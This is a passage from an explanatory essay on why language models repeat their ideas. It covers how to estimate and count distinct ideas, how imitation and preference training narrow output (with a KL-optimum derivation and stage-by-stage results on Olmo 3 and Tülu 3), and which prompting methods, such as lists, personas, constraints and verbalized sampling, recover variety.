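Suppose that 0.1% of pairs of different ideas exceed the similarity cut-off, and that the pairs are independent. A new idea then has a 0.999 probability of avoiding a false match in each comparison. The filter wrongly rejects a new idea 18% of the time after 200 earlier samples, 63% after 1,000, and 98% after 4,000 (0.999^4000 is about 0.018).

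Even if a model never repeated itself, this filter would accept only about 980 of its 4,000 ideas, and the total would never pass 1,000. The false plateau lies at 1 divided by the false-match rate. A rate of 0.5% would therefore produce a plateau at 200, the number that Si and colleagues reported, even if none of the ideas were real repeats.

Their plateau may still be real despite this calculation. Their pool did contain genuine restatements, and they had looked at pairs before choosing the cut-off. But if 0.5% of pairs of different ideas are falsely matched, someone reading 200 such pairs at random would find only one false match on average, and might easily overlook the problem.

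Assuming independence also makes the calculation too pessimistic. In the running example, 900 samples use the two-copies argument. A new argument that is unlike one of them is probably unlike most of the others, so they are not 900 separate chances of a false match. In the extreme case where all versions of an idea behave identically, comparing a new argument with 4,000 samples is the same as comparing it with 200 distinct ones, and the filter wrongly rejects 18% of new arguments instead of 98%. The true figure lies between the two. Comparing each new sample only with the distinct ideas already accepted reduces these false rejections but does not eliminate them.

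Running the filter on 200 arguments that a careful reader has confirmed to be different tests its false-match rate directly. The arguments form 19,900 pairs, so a false-match rate of 0.1% would produce about 20 matches and a rate of 0.5% about 100. The test arguments should be in the model's style and on the same question, because shared topic and phrasing raise the similarity.

The filter can also miss a paraphrase and count an old idea as a new one, usually as an idea seen once. Both estimators are sensitive to this mistake. Suppose that 15 of the 40 arguments seen once are actually paraphrases of common ones (again an invented figure). The Good–Turing estimate then falls from 1% to about 0.6%, and the Chao1 estimate falls from 40 unseen arguments to about 16. Checking those 40 arguments by hand takes forty minutes at a minute each, and few other checks improve the estimates as much for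 so little work.

### Getting closer to human ideas

A result from product design seems to conflict with the plateau. Terwiesch and colleagues tested whether a large enough pool of model ideas would eventually cover the range of ideas that people produce. For each of the 200 student ideas from their earlier comparison, they found the closest idea in a pool from GPT-4o, measuring distance as 1 minus cosine similarity. They enlarged the pool in steps from 100 to 1,000 ideas.

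The average distance from a student idea to its nearest model idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478. The largest distance, for the student idea hardest to match, fell from 0.762 to 0.711. The researchers saw no sign of a plateau and concluded that generating more ideas would continue to reduce these distances, though the model might never match some human ideas.

The different sizes of the two studies explain part of the contrast, since a curve can still be rising at 1,000 samples and be flat at 4,000. More importantly, the studies measured different things. Si and colleagues compared the model's ideas with one another, whereas Terwiesch and colleagues measured how close the output came to a fixed set of students' ideas. A model could keep producing distinct ideas in areas no student had thought of without changing that distance.

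The distance from a human idea to the nearest sample in the pool can also fall without any new idea. Adding samples can never increase this distance, and each rewording of an old idea has a slightly different embedding, which may happen to lie closer to the human idea. Suppose a philosopher has argued that a person's wedding vows bind the person's copy. The nearest sample in the pool is an argument about a promise to a friend, at a distance of 0.40. A later sample tells the same story about a promise to a fiancée, at a distance of 0.33 (both distances are invented). The pool now covers the philosopher's argument better by this measure, but a reader would treat the two samples as the same idea.

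How much of the measured improvement came from rewording is unknown. One way to find out would be to have a model paraphrase the first 100 ideas until there were 1,000 texts, and then measure how far the distances fell. The improvement was also small. Ten times as many ideas reduced the average distance by about 12% and the largest by about 7%. If each further tenfold increase brought the same reduction of 0.068, the average distance would still be about 0.41 with 10,000 ideas. The experiment supports generating a larger pool when ideas cost little to generate, but it doesn't show that the model's supply of distinct ideas was still growing.

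### How fast diversity grows in essays

Another way to compare sources is to measure how much variety each additional text adds to a collection. *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, by Moon, Green and Kushlev, calls this the *diversity growth rate*. In three preregistered studies of 2,200 college admissions essays, they found that each additional human essay added more variety than each additional GPT-4 essay. The gap widened as they included more essays, and it persisted when they changed the prompts and the model's settings.

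An early version of the analysis shows how such a measure works. Moon, Kronthal and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Generated Content Achieves More Divergence than LLM-Generated Content*, picked 200 essays at random from an archive of about 50,000 and compared them with essays by GPT-4. They scored the range of meaning in a text, multiplied by 1,000. Single essays scored almost the same, with averages of 829.9 for the applicants and 826.9 for GPT-4. The researchers then repeatedly pooled random groups of 2 to 34 essays, scored each pool, and fitted the gain over a single essay to the logarithm of the number of essays, n:

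gain for human essays ≈ 3.00 + 0.59 × ln n

gain for GPT-4 essays ≈ 0.54 + 0.04 × ln n

At 34 essays, the human pool had gained about 5.1 points and the GPT-4 pool about 0.7. Each doubling added 0.41 points to the human pool and 0.03 to the GPT-4 pool. A second human sample, balanced across six racial and ethnic groups, grew faster than the first, with a slope of 0.77, as one would expect if the variety comes from differences between people.

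These gains are modest next to the differences between individual human essays, whose scores had a standard deviation of about 8 points. The curves also stop at 34 essays, and the logarithmic formula fitted the GPT-4 data poorly, so extending it to thousands of samples would be unwise. Most importantly, the score measures the range of meaning rather than the number of ideas. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* that language models make the surface of texts more diverse while the underlying ideas become more alike. If they are right, a score based on wording could keep rising after new ideas had stopped appearing. The growth rate is useful for comparing two prompts or two sources under the same conditions, but deciding when to stop sampling requires counts of distinct ideas.

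### When to stop

The decision depends on what another new idea is worth. One more sample has a certain cost, mostly the time to check it, and a chance of being new that Good–Turing can estimate. The researcher should stop when

ideas seen once ÷ samples drawn < cost of one sample ÷ value of one new idea

If checking a sample takes a minute and the researcher would spend half an hour to get one new argument, the threshold is 1/30, or 3.3%. The running example is already at 1%, so each new argument takes 100 minutes of checking, and the researcher should have stopped earlier. The formula uses the value of an average new idea, good or bad. If only one new argument in ten is worth keeping, each useful one takes nearly 17 hours of checking.

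Software that removes near-duplicates makes each sample much less work to check, which justifies a lower stopping threshold. But a lower threshold means a longer run, in which a small false-match rate can do more damage. A researcher who relies on the filter should test it before treating a flat curve as a reason to stop.

It makes sense to draw batches of perhaps 500 samples in fresh sessions and recalculate the estimate after each batch. A single batch is unreliable. At a true rate of 1%, it would contain about five new ideas on average, but two or eight would not be surprising. It is safer to stop only after the estimate has stayed below the threshold for two batches in a row and someone has read the ideas that appeared only once to confirm that they are distinct.

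Stopping means missing some rare ideas, which matters more in some fields than in others. Among the product and business ideas that Kornish and Ulrich studied, those least similar to the others were not generally the most valuable. A philosopher looking for an argument that nobody has made has more reason to care about rare ideas, and should assign a higher value to each new idea before applying the rule.

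The rule applies to one combination of model, prompt and settings. A researcher who changes any of these is sampling from a different distribution and has to start the estimate again. The researcher should still compare the new results with the 200 arguments already found, so that only arguments the first run missed count as new.

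## How training makes a model repeat itself

The number of distinct ideas a researcher can draw from a model depends on the probabilities of its possible answers, which training sets. *Mode collapse* is the concentration of a model's output on a few likely answers when many others would be acceptable (a mode is a peak in a probability distribution). In the models whose training stages researchers have compared, most of the loss in variety occurred before preference training began. Many researchers nevertheless blame post-training, and preference training in particular, and there is a good mathematical argument for that view.

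### An early comparison

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained only to imitate example answers with models that then went through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the classic form of preference training, which uses a reward model. Both kinds started from LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta. The researchers drew 16 answers to each of 500 inputs and measured how much the wording varied, how similar the embeddings were, and how often sentences from different answers contradicted or implied one another.

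After preference training, models' answers to the same input varied substantially less. On some measures, even their answers to different inputs became more alike. But the preference-trained models gave better answers, including to kinds of input they had not been trained on.

This comparison started from imitation-trained models, so it could not show how much variety that training had already removed. The following year, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that imitation and reward-based training have different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and of finished outputs.

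### What the best possible model would do

If developers trained a model only to maximise its average reward, the best possible model would always give the highest-scoring answer. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, often the imitation-trained version, to keep the text coherent. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure towards a single answer, and that the penalty only opposes it.

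The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Let p(y) be the probability of answer y in the model under training, q(y) its probability in the reference model, and R(y) its reward. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(p, q)

where KL(p, q) = the sum of p(y) × ln(p(y) ÷ q(y)) over all answers

The divergence is zero when the two models have identical probabilities and positive otherwise. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes departures from the reference model.

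A few lines of algebra give the best possible p. Both terms are averages over the model's answers, so they combine into one sum:

the sum of p(y) × [R(y) − β × ln(p(y) ÷ q(y))]

Since R(y) equals β × ln(exp(R(y)/β)), the reward can move inside the logarithm, and the bracket becomes

−β × ln(p(y) ÷ [q(y) × exp(R(y)/β)])

The products q(y) × exp(R(y)/β) do not usually add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a proper set of probabilities, which we can call G. The whole expression is then β × ln Z − β × KL(p, G). Training cannot change the first term, and the second is never above zero. It reaches zero only when p equals G, so the optimum is

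new probability = reference probability × exp(reward/β) ÷ Z

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, used this known result to work out when a perfectly trained model would still be varied. Their paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026. They compared two answers at a time, which makes Z cancel:

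new ratio of probabilities = reference ratio × exp(difference in reward ÷ β)

### Equal rewards and small differences

When two answers earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. Suppose a reference model produces one correct answer 40% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. With a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for wrong ones, and a β of 0.1, the optimum is about 80% for the first correct answer and 20% for the second, still a four-to-one ratio, while wrong answers almost disappear. A smaller β would remove even more of the wrong answers but would not change that ratio.

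In this case, the formula preserves an imbalance without making it worse, but real training can make it worse. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured, but sometimes 2. The theoretical optimum would have kept both numbers in their original ratio, so the training process probably caused the loss. During training, chance can eliminate an answer that the reward gives no reason to drop.

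Unequal rewards cause narrowing even in theory. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce two arguments, and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher. At the optimum, the ratio depends on β as follows:

| β | How many times likelier the higher-scoring argument becomes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 |
| 0.001 | more than 10^43 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe the last value of β as commonly used. Kirk and colleagues used 0.05, although values from different studies are hard to compare because reward scales differ. A difference of 0.1 between the reward scores of two philosophical arguments might mean nothing. A reward model will rarely give two equally good arguments exactly the same score, and with a small β, the trained model can end up almost always producing the one that happened to score higher.

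*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer possible under the reference model keeps a probability above zero. This is mathematically correct, but an answer with a probability of 1 in 10^43 will almost certainly not appear in 4,000 samples.

The formula can also favour rare answers. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, a common answer has a reward of 0.75, and an answer about one seventh as likely before training has a reward of 1. The two become equally likely when β is about 0.13, and at lower values the rare answer becomes more likely than the common one. Preference training could therefore make a rare argument common, but only if the reward model gave it a higher reward.

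GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards so that the model keeps several good answers. Their method picks one good answer as an anchor and gives every other answer above a quality threshold a bonus that grows with its rarity. The bonus exactly cancels the difference in reference probabilities, so all the good answers become equally likely at the optimum. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs with this change produced both numbers about equally often.

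The results for open-ended questions were mixed. In one test, a chat model gave an average of 4.01 functionally different answers before training, 3.88 and 3.96 after two standard kinds of reinforcement learning, and 4.14 or 4.62 with the new method, depending on the form of the penalty. But diversity measured by embeddings fell from 0.220 before training to 0.193 or lower after every method. One likely reason is that the new method equalises the probabilities of answers, so an idea that can be phrased in a thousand ways still appears far more often than one that can be phrased in ten.

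### Raters who prefer familiar text

When rewards come from human preferences, and people systematically favour familiar text, the most common answers earn the highest rewards. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this preference for familiar text *typicality bias*. They cite psychological findings that people like what they have met before and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

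As a measure of how typical a text is, Zhang and colleagues use the logarithm of its probability in a base model. They then split the reward into two parts, leaving aside random noise:

reward = true quality + α × ln(reference probability)

A positive α means that, of two equally good answers, the more typical one gets the higher reward. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

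reference probability × exp(true quality/β) × exp((α/β) × ln(reference probability))

The last factor is the reference probability raised to the power α/β. For answers of equal true quality, the result is therefore

new probability ∝ (reference probability)^(1 + α/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Whenever α is positive, the exponent exceeds 1, so common answers gain and rare ones lose, even though no answer is better than another.

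In an invented example, separate from the 4,000 arguments discussed so far, a reference model answers the question about the perfect copy with one of four equally good theses, with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3, so we cube each probability and divide by the sum of the cubes, 0.1555. All the figures in the table are invented or calculated from invented ones.

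| Thesis | Before | After | Expected in 4,000 samples, before | Expected in 4,000 samples, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The copy is someone else | 50% | 80.4% | 2,000 | 3,215 |
| The copy is the same person | 30% | 17.4% | 1,200 | 695 |
| The question has no definite answer | 15% | 2.2% | 600 | 87 |
| The answer depends on social convention | 5% | 0.08% | 200 | 3 |

The rarest thesis falls from one sample in 20 to about one in 1,240. The effective number of theses, calculated from these shares, falls from 3.1 to 1.8. An exponent of 3 has the same effect as a temperature of one third would have if temperature acted on whole answers. But temperature acts on tokens, so raising it can't simply reverse the effect.

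Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a public collection of rated answers. They selected 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had equal ratings for correctness. The more typical answer in a pair tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 when they used one base model to measure typicality, and 0.65 ± 0.07 when they used another.

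Raters therefore seem to favour typical text, but these numbers don't give the exponent for a real model, so the exponent of 3 in the example is just an illustration. The researchers calculated typicality per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to only 0.0057 for the whole answer. If β were 0.05 and the reward had the same scale as the helpfulness marks, the exponent would be about 1.1. Putting 0.57 straight into the formula would give 12.4.

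Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clearly organised answer may be both more predictable to a base model and more helpful. If so, part of the measured α reflects helpfulness rather than bias. The bias applies to whole texts, so an unusual thesis in fluent, conventional prose may be penalised less than the four-thesis example suggests.

### Losses at each stage

The formulas show that preference training can narrow a model's output, but researchers have to measure the output after each training stage to find out by how much. Few companies release the intermediate versions of a model that this requires, but those of Olmo 3, a family of open models, are public. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses them to track diversity from the base model onwards.

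They compared three ways of training the same seven-billion-parameter base model. The Think version learns to write out its reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly. Both go through imitation, preference training and then reinforcement learning, in which a program checks whether answers are correct or follow the instructions. The preference stage uses direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model but is derived from the same objective, reward minus a KL penalty. The third version, RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

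The researchers drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, computer programs and mathematics. They removed any written-out reasoning and measured diversity as the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Imitation | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
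|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the first two versions, most of the loss of diversity came from training the model to imitate example answers. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep fall in Think to its examples, about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by only two other models. A model that learns to copy two similar models will sound like them whatever the prompt. Think also lost more diversity than Instruct on all 15 tasks, which fits that explanation.

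Instruct's developers started from Think after imitation training, rather than from the base model, and trained it further on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several OpenAI models. This second round restored about 40% of the lost diversity on the median task, so Instruct's 38% loss is what remained after a partial recovery. Broader examples appear to help, though some of the recovery could come simply from retraining a model that had already collapsed.

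Preference training then removed 23% of the base diversity from Instruct but only 4% from Think. The two versions used different preference data, but Karouzos and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how little diversity Think had left before this stage.

The 93% for RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning need not cause a large loss. It does not rule out preference training as a cause, because RL-Zero skipped both preference training and imitation. RL-Zero's rewards also came from checks on the answers, and its training had no KL penalty, so the result is weak evidence about rewards based on human taste. RL-Zero also improved much less on many tasks. It solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think, and a language model judge rated its stories no better than the base model's.

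Zhang and colleagues found a similar order of losses in Tülu 3 70B, a larger open model built on Meta's Llama 3.1. They asked it to continue poems and measured diversity as 1 minus the average cosine similarity. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after imitation and 10.8% after preference training. Imitation removed more in absolute terms, although preference training still took away almost half of what was left. (Their paper takes its name from a prompting method that recovers some of the loss, by asking for several answers together with their probabilities.)

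Training reduced variety of meaning in Olmo 3 more than variety of wording. Averaged over tasks, the effective number of different answers among 16 fell from about 3.4 in the base model to 1.8 in the finished models. For stories, it fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, while Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A reader of those stories would keep seeing new phrases in the same kind of story, much as the Anna story retells the two-copies argument.

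The diversity of Think's answers fell most sharply on the questions that matter most for generating philosophical ideas. It fell by 78% on PRISM, a collection of conversations about contested values, and by 79% on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. A narrower range of answers can be an improvement when a question invites a misconception, but not when thoughtful people disagree about the answer.

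Even so, a program that looks for contradictions found that Think's answers on PRISM contradicted one another more than they agreed, while Instruct's no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions came from different points of view or from plain inconsistency. Embedding similarity alone could have missed them, since opposed answers can have similar embeddings.

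The researchers also tested whether reasoning before answering causes the loss of diversity, by making the Think models answer without reasoning first. Accuracy fell, by as much as 32% on some mathematics and programming tasks, but diversity rose only slightly, and only on stories and one set of instructions. Training had evidently changed the answers the model gives even without reasoning, so turning off the reasoning mode is unlikely to bring back many lost ideas.

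### Lost errors and lost alternatives

Some of the diversity lost in training was not useful because it came from wrong answers. If a base model gives eight correct and eight wrong solutions to a problem, the wrong ones may differ in many ways. Training that replaces them with correct solutions will lower the diversity score, even if the model can still use as many correct methods as before.

To separate the loss of good answers from the removal of errors, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers and measured diversity among all 16 answers, then among only the correct ones. If diversity falls as much among the correct answers as it does overall, training has narrowed the range of good answers. If it barely changes among the correct answers, the overall fall came mostly from removing errors.

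The split varied widely by task. For instructions with checkable requirements, diversity among correct answers fell 83% as much as overall diversity. The figure was 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of programming problems, and under 10% for another, where nearly all the measured loss came from removing wrong programs. That last figure depends on general text embeddings, however, and Think's correct programs were still rather alike by a measure of program structure.

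Nobody can divide the arguments about the perfect copy the same way, because there is no list of correct ones. A base model's wider range would surely include arguments that are confused, drift off the subject, or stop halfway. The judge model picked the finished Think and Instruct stories over the base model's stories more than 97% of the time. So a researcher who measures a 60% loss of diversity in philosophical arguments can't tell how much of that diversity was worth keeping without reading both sets.

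### Repetition in base models

Imitation may narrow a model so quickly because the preferred answers are already in the base model. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that pre-training creates the narrowness and later stages reveal or amplify it.

They drew 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 models after each stage of post-training. After the imitation stage, the average cosine similarity between answers to the same prompt was above 0.7 for most prompts. Preference training and reinforcement learning raised it only modestly, and the prompts with the most uniform answers stayed largely the same (rank correlations between stages were 0.87 or higher). But the prompts came from a collection known to produce similar answers, which left less variety for the later stages to remove. This may explain why Karouzos and colleagues found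 that preference training had a much larger effect in Instruct.

Fortier and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, on about a thousand example answers, including 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors were about the five topics they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope), and none used the images they expected the model to produce most often. The metaphors taught only the format "[topic] is a [something]". Even so, for every topic except hope, the trained model used one image clearly more often than any other. The examples couldn't have supplied these preferences, so they probably came from pre-training.

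In a further test, the researchers added one new metaphor per topic. When it used an image that the model already favoured, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers, but when it used the sixth most common image, the share stayed between 1% and 12%. The model had never used food images for these topics, and one example did not teach it to use them at all. After one example comparing time to a sandwich, the model still called time a river in 48% of its metaphors. The researchers had to repeat the sandwich example five to seven times before the model learned it.

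Imitation training thus strengthened existing favourites far more easily than it created new ones. This is compatible with the finding that the choice of example answers matters, because Fortier and colleagues changed individual examples in a small set, while the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 learned from millions of examples from different sources.

The most direct evidence comes from base models, which have had no post-training. When Fortier and colleagues gave them a plain opening such as "Here is a metaphor about time", the completions were fairly varied and included comparisons to a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the opening, Llama 3.1 called time a river in 87% of completions, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 called it a thief in 85% and 76%. The effect was much weaker for some other topics. For example, the most common image for nostalgia appeared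 in only 16% to 31% of completions.

A base model continues the kind of document it seems to have been given, and those opening words suggest a reply from an assistant. Recent web text contains many such replies from chatbots. Fortier and colleagues suspect that Qwen3, which needed the least prompting to converge, was trained on more text of this kind. Today's base models could therefore have learned some of their narrowness from the output of earlier, post-trained models. The researchers did not examine the pre-training data, and five metaphors can't show that philosophical arguments behave the same way.

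*The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares the base and fully trained versions of Qwen3-14B and reaches the opposite conclusion. It attributes the difference in repetition to post-training and rules out pre-training as the cause. Each version answered 200 TruthfulQA questions ten times each, and a program grouped answers that shared enough pairs of neighbouring words. The base model's ten answers formed 9.26 groups on average, and the fully trained model's formed 3.58. All ten answers fell into one group on 1% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the fully trained model.

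That goes too far. The program counts a paraphrase with different words as a new group, so 9.26 groups may contain far fewer than nine ideas. The comparison also combines imitation and preference training. But the gap is too large to dismiss easily, and it fits the metaphor experiment better than the two conclusions suggest. A base model can produce varied text in one context and very uniform text in another. Post-training makes the model answer as an assistant nearly all the time, which keeps it in the more uniform context, and then makes its answers even less varied.

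### How much preference training is to blame

The stage-by-stage measurements roughly show how much of the lost diversity is due to preference training and how much to earlier stages. The first column gives preference training's share of the total loss from the base model to the end of preference training. The second gives the share of the diversity remaining at the start of preference training that this stage removed.

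| Model | Share of the total loss | Share of what was left |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | 6% | 11% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 38% | 37% |
| Tülu 3 70B, poems | 29% | 48% |

Preference training contributed to repetition in all three models but was not the largest cause in any of them. The second column shows that its effect can still be strong when imitation has left some variety. Later stages always look less harmful in the first column because they can remove only the variety that earlier stages left. None of these experiments applied preference training directly to a base model, which would be the cleanest test of its effect alone.

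Preference training may also reduce diversity indirectly. Developers often train new models to imitate the answers of finished chat models, as Olmo 3's developers did with GPT-4, and those chat models have usually had preference training themselves. When a new model copies their uniform answers, the lost diversity is counted as an effect of imitation, even if raters' taste for familiar text caused some of it in the earlier model. The measured losses may also overstate the harm, because part of the loss at every stage comes from removing bad answers.

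Outsiders can't make this division for the 4,000 research ideas that Si and colleagues used to draw attention to the problem, because Anthropic has not released the intermediate versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The open models show that avoiding preference training would not have been enough to preserve diversity. Immediately before that stage, the three models in the table had already fallen to 38%, 62% and 46% of their base models' diversity.

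## Getting more distinct ideas from the same number of samples

Most people who use a model to generate ideas can't retrain it, but they can change what they ask for and how they divide the requests among sessions. Such changes can raise a diversity score in different ways. The model may express the same ideas in more varied wording, which can raise a score based on embeddings without adding any distinct ideas. It may produce ideas that were always possible but rare. Or a person or a source text may supply material that the model would have been unlikely to produce unprompted.

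### Lists instead of fresh sessions

The easiest change is to ask for many ideas per session instead of one. Terwiesch and colleagues tested this and several other methods on their usual task, inventing cheap products for college students. The scores below are 1 minus the average similarity among 100 ideas, so a higher score means more varied ideas. GPT-4o produced all the model ideas except those in the second row.

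| How the ideas arose | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Models from four vendors, pooled | 0.763 |
| A random persona for each session | 0.757 |
| New solutions to problems that students had picked | 0.739 |
| A random constraint for each session | 0.735 |
| Drafting ten ideas, revising them, then writing them out | 0.698 |
| A random Shakespeare sonnet for each session | 0.686 |
| Plain lists of 100 | 0.679 |
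| Making each idea "bolder", twice | 0.575 |
| One idea per fresh session | 0.452 |

The gap between fresh sessions and lists is larger than the gap between lists and students. Avoiding repeats within a list can't directly explain most of the gain, because the 100 ideas behind the list score came from 20 different sessions, and only about one pair of ideas in twenty came from the same session. Position in the list probably matters more. With one idea per session, all 100 ideas are first ideas, and fresh sessions tend to start with similar ideas. In the sample from lists, only about one idea in 100 came first, and the model wrote the others after it had already listed some of its most likely ideas.

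The amount of text a model could take in used to limit the length of a list of ideas. The GPT-4 version in the original product study could hold about 80 ideas, so the researchers had it summarize the earlier ones briefly and added the summaries to the next prompt with an instruction not to repeat them. The same method would extend a list into the thousands today. It doesn't prevent all repeats, since the pool of Si and colleagues filled with them even though every prompt listed the earlier titles.

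Temperature has a smaller effect. GPT-4o's lists scored 0.618 at temperature 0 and 0.679 at 1, and higher settings added variety but lowered quality. Deng and colleagues also found that raising the temperature did not close the gap with people. For this kind of work, it makes sense to leave the temperature at 1 and focus on other methods.

### Personas and constraints

In the persona test, each of the 20 sessions began by assigning GPT-4o the role of a particular student, such as a nursing student who works night shifts. In the constraint test, each session instead had a requirement, such as that the product must fold flat to fit in an envelope. Such requirements rule out the easiest answers. The sonnets served as a comparison because they add random text unrelated to products. They scored so close to plain lists that the difference could be chance. Random text therefore does little by itself,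 and useful additions probably have to relate to the task.

Terwiesch and colleagues tried five levels of eccentricity for each method and found that stranger additions were not reliably better. Among the personas, students with varied backgrounds produced the most diverse ideas, near-identical business undergraduates produced the least diverse, and outlandish characters such as a Mars colonist or a sentient cloud fell in between. The best constraints were extreme but physically possible, such as working at the summit of Mount Everest or fitting inside a walnut shell. Impossible ones, such as running on happiness, produced a smaller gain.

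The researchers report only diversity for these variants, so any loss in quality is unknown. For example, a product that fits inside a walnut shell may well appeal to fewer buyers.

Personas don't always help. In the circular economy data that Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed, random personas made GPT-4's ideas more alike. Average similarity rose from 0.465 to 0.560 for problems proposed one at a time, and also rose in the other three comparisons. Each set held only 30 model ideas, and differences in the task or personas may explain why this result conflicts with those where personas helped.

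The fitness study by Deng and colleagues provides better evidence because it counted categories, which depend less on wording. They gave each of 99 GPT-4o sessions a persona and asked for ten ideas. Some personas were famous fitness entrepreneurs, such as the founder of Lululemon. Others were drawn at random from a public collection of over 200,000 synthetic identities, and included a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding and an award-winning ink chemist. The ideas covered 89 combinations of categories without personas, 164 with entrepreneurs, and 208 with synthetic identities, the same number as the human participants' ideas.

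Entrepreneurs may do worse because texts often mention them together, so their names lead the model to similar ideas. Deng and colleagues argue that a persona moves a session to a different starting point, and that the real person's creativity makes no difference. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the newer model they tested, ordinary people still did better than entrepreneurs, but by a smaller margin.

Personas also have a drawback. The persona stays in the prompt throughout, and ideas within a session became more alike. Deng and colleagues reduced this problem by having the model write short titles, change them until they differed, and only then expand them into full ideas. Short titles leave less text to influence later ideas. Combining this procedure with ordinary personas produced the most diverse ideas, more diverse than people's. Terwiesch and colleagues used a similar procedure without personas and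 gained little over plain lists (0.698 against 0.679), which suggests that it works best when combined with something that changes the starting point, such as a persona.

A new persona can easily lead to a new product, because a nurse and an ink chemist have different needs as buyers. For arguments about the perfect copy, a new persona might change only the setting, with the model repeating the two-copies argument in a hospital or a laboratory. Constraints on the reasoning look more promising. For example, the prompt could require one session to argue without mentioning a second copy and another to convince someone who thinks memory is irrelevant to identity. None of these studies tested such constraints on philosophical arguments.

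### Why "bolder" made the ideas more alike

Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4o make each of 100 ideas bolder, then repeated the step on the results. The model added a scent to many of the products, and the diversity score was 0.575, well below the score for plain lists. The researchers had expected that asking for bolder ideas would increase diversity.

Each request covered a single idea, so it didn't ask the model to make that idea different from the other 99. The model seems to have a few standard ways of making a product look daring, and it applied them everywhere. Adding scent to a notebook may make it more novel, but adding scent to a hundred products makes them less diverse as a group. The prompt for drafting and revising also used the word "bold", but it showed the model ten ideas together and asked it to make them different from each other.

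Changing the wording of the original request is a milder version of the same approach. For *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics, such as time, love and food, with 50 answers per model and topic. They compared a plain request with five other wordings chosen in advance. One addressed the model as a poet known for startling imagery. Another told it to think of the metaphor most language models would produce and then take a different approach.

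The embeddings spread out a great deal. With the poet prompt, one measure of how many independent directions the answers use rose from 13.8 to 44.8. The researchers then had a language model label the core idea of each answer. The effective number of ideas was 3.34 for the plain request, 3.99 for the poet prompt and 3.97 for the instruction to avoid the usual metaphor. Neither increase was statistically significant.

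A test across 12 topics could easily miss a real increase of a fifth, so the result doesn't show that rewording never brings new ideas. Among the answers that the labeller could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the share of answers it could not classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of those answers may contain new metaphors, and others may be muddled. A researcher who saw only the embedding score would conclude that the poet prompt had tripled the variety, but the count of ideas does not support that conclusion.

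### Asking for a range of answers

Schaeffer and colleagues examined what models compare time to and found a river in 80.5% of the 750 answers to the plain request. The rest contained many rarer images, mostly because some models offered several metaphors instead of one. The models could produce these rarer metaphors but rarely gave them first. Of the 37 images, 26 appeared only in answers that gave several metaphors. The effective number of images was 6.23 over all answers and 1.86 over the single-metaphor answers.

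Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in the paper on typicality bias, deliberately uses this. The user asks for, say, five arguments about the perfect copy with the probability of each, and repeats the request in fresh sessions. A stricter version asks only for answers with a stated probability below 10%. Zhang and colleagues reason that the most typical reply to a request for one argument is the most typical argument, but the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a list that resembles the range of answers in the pre-training data.

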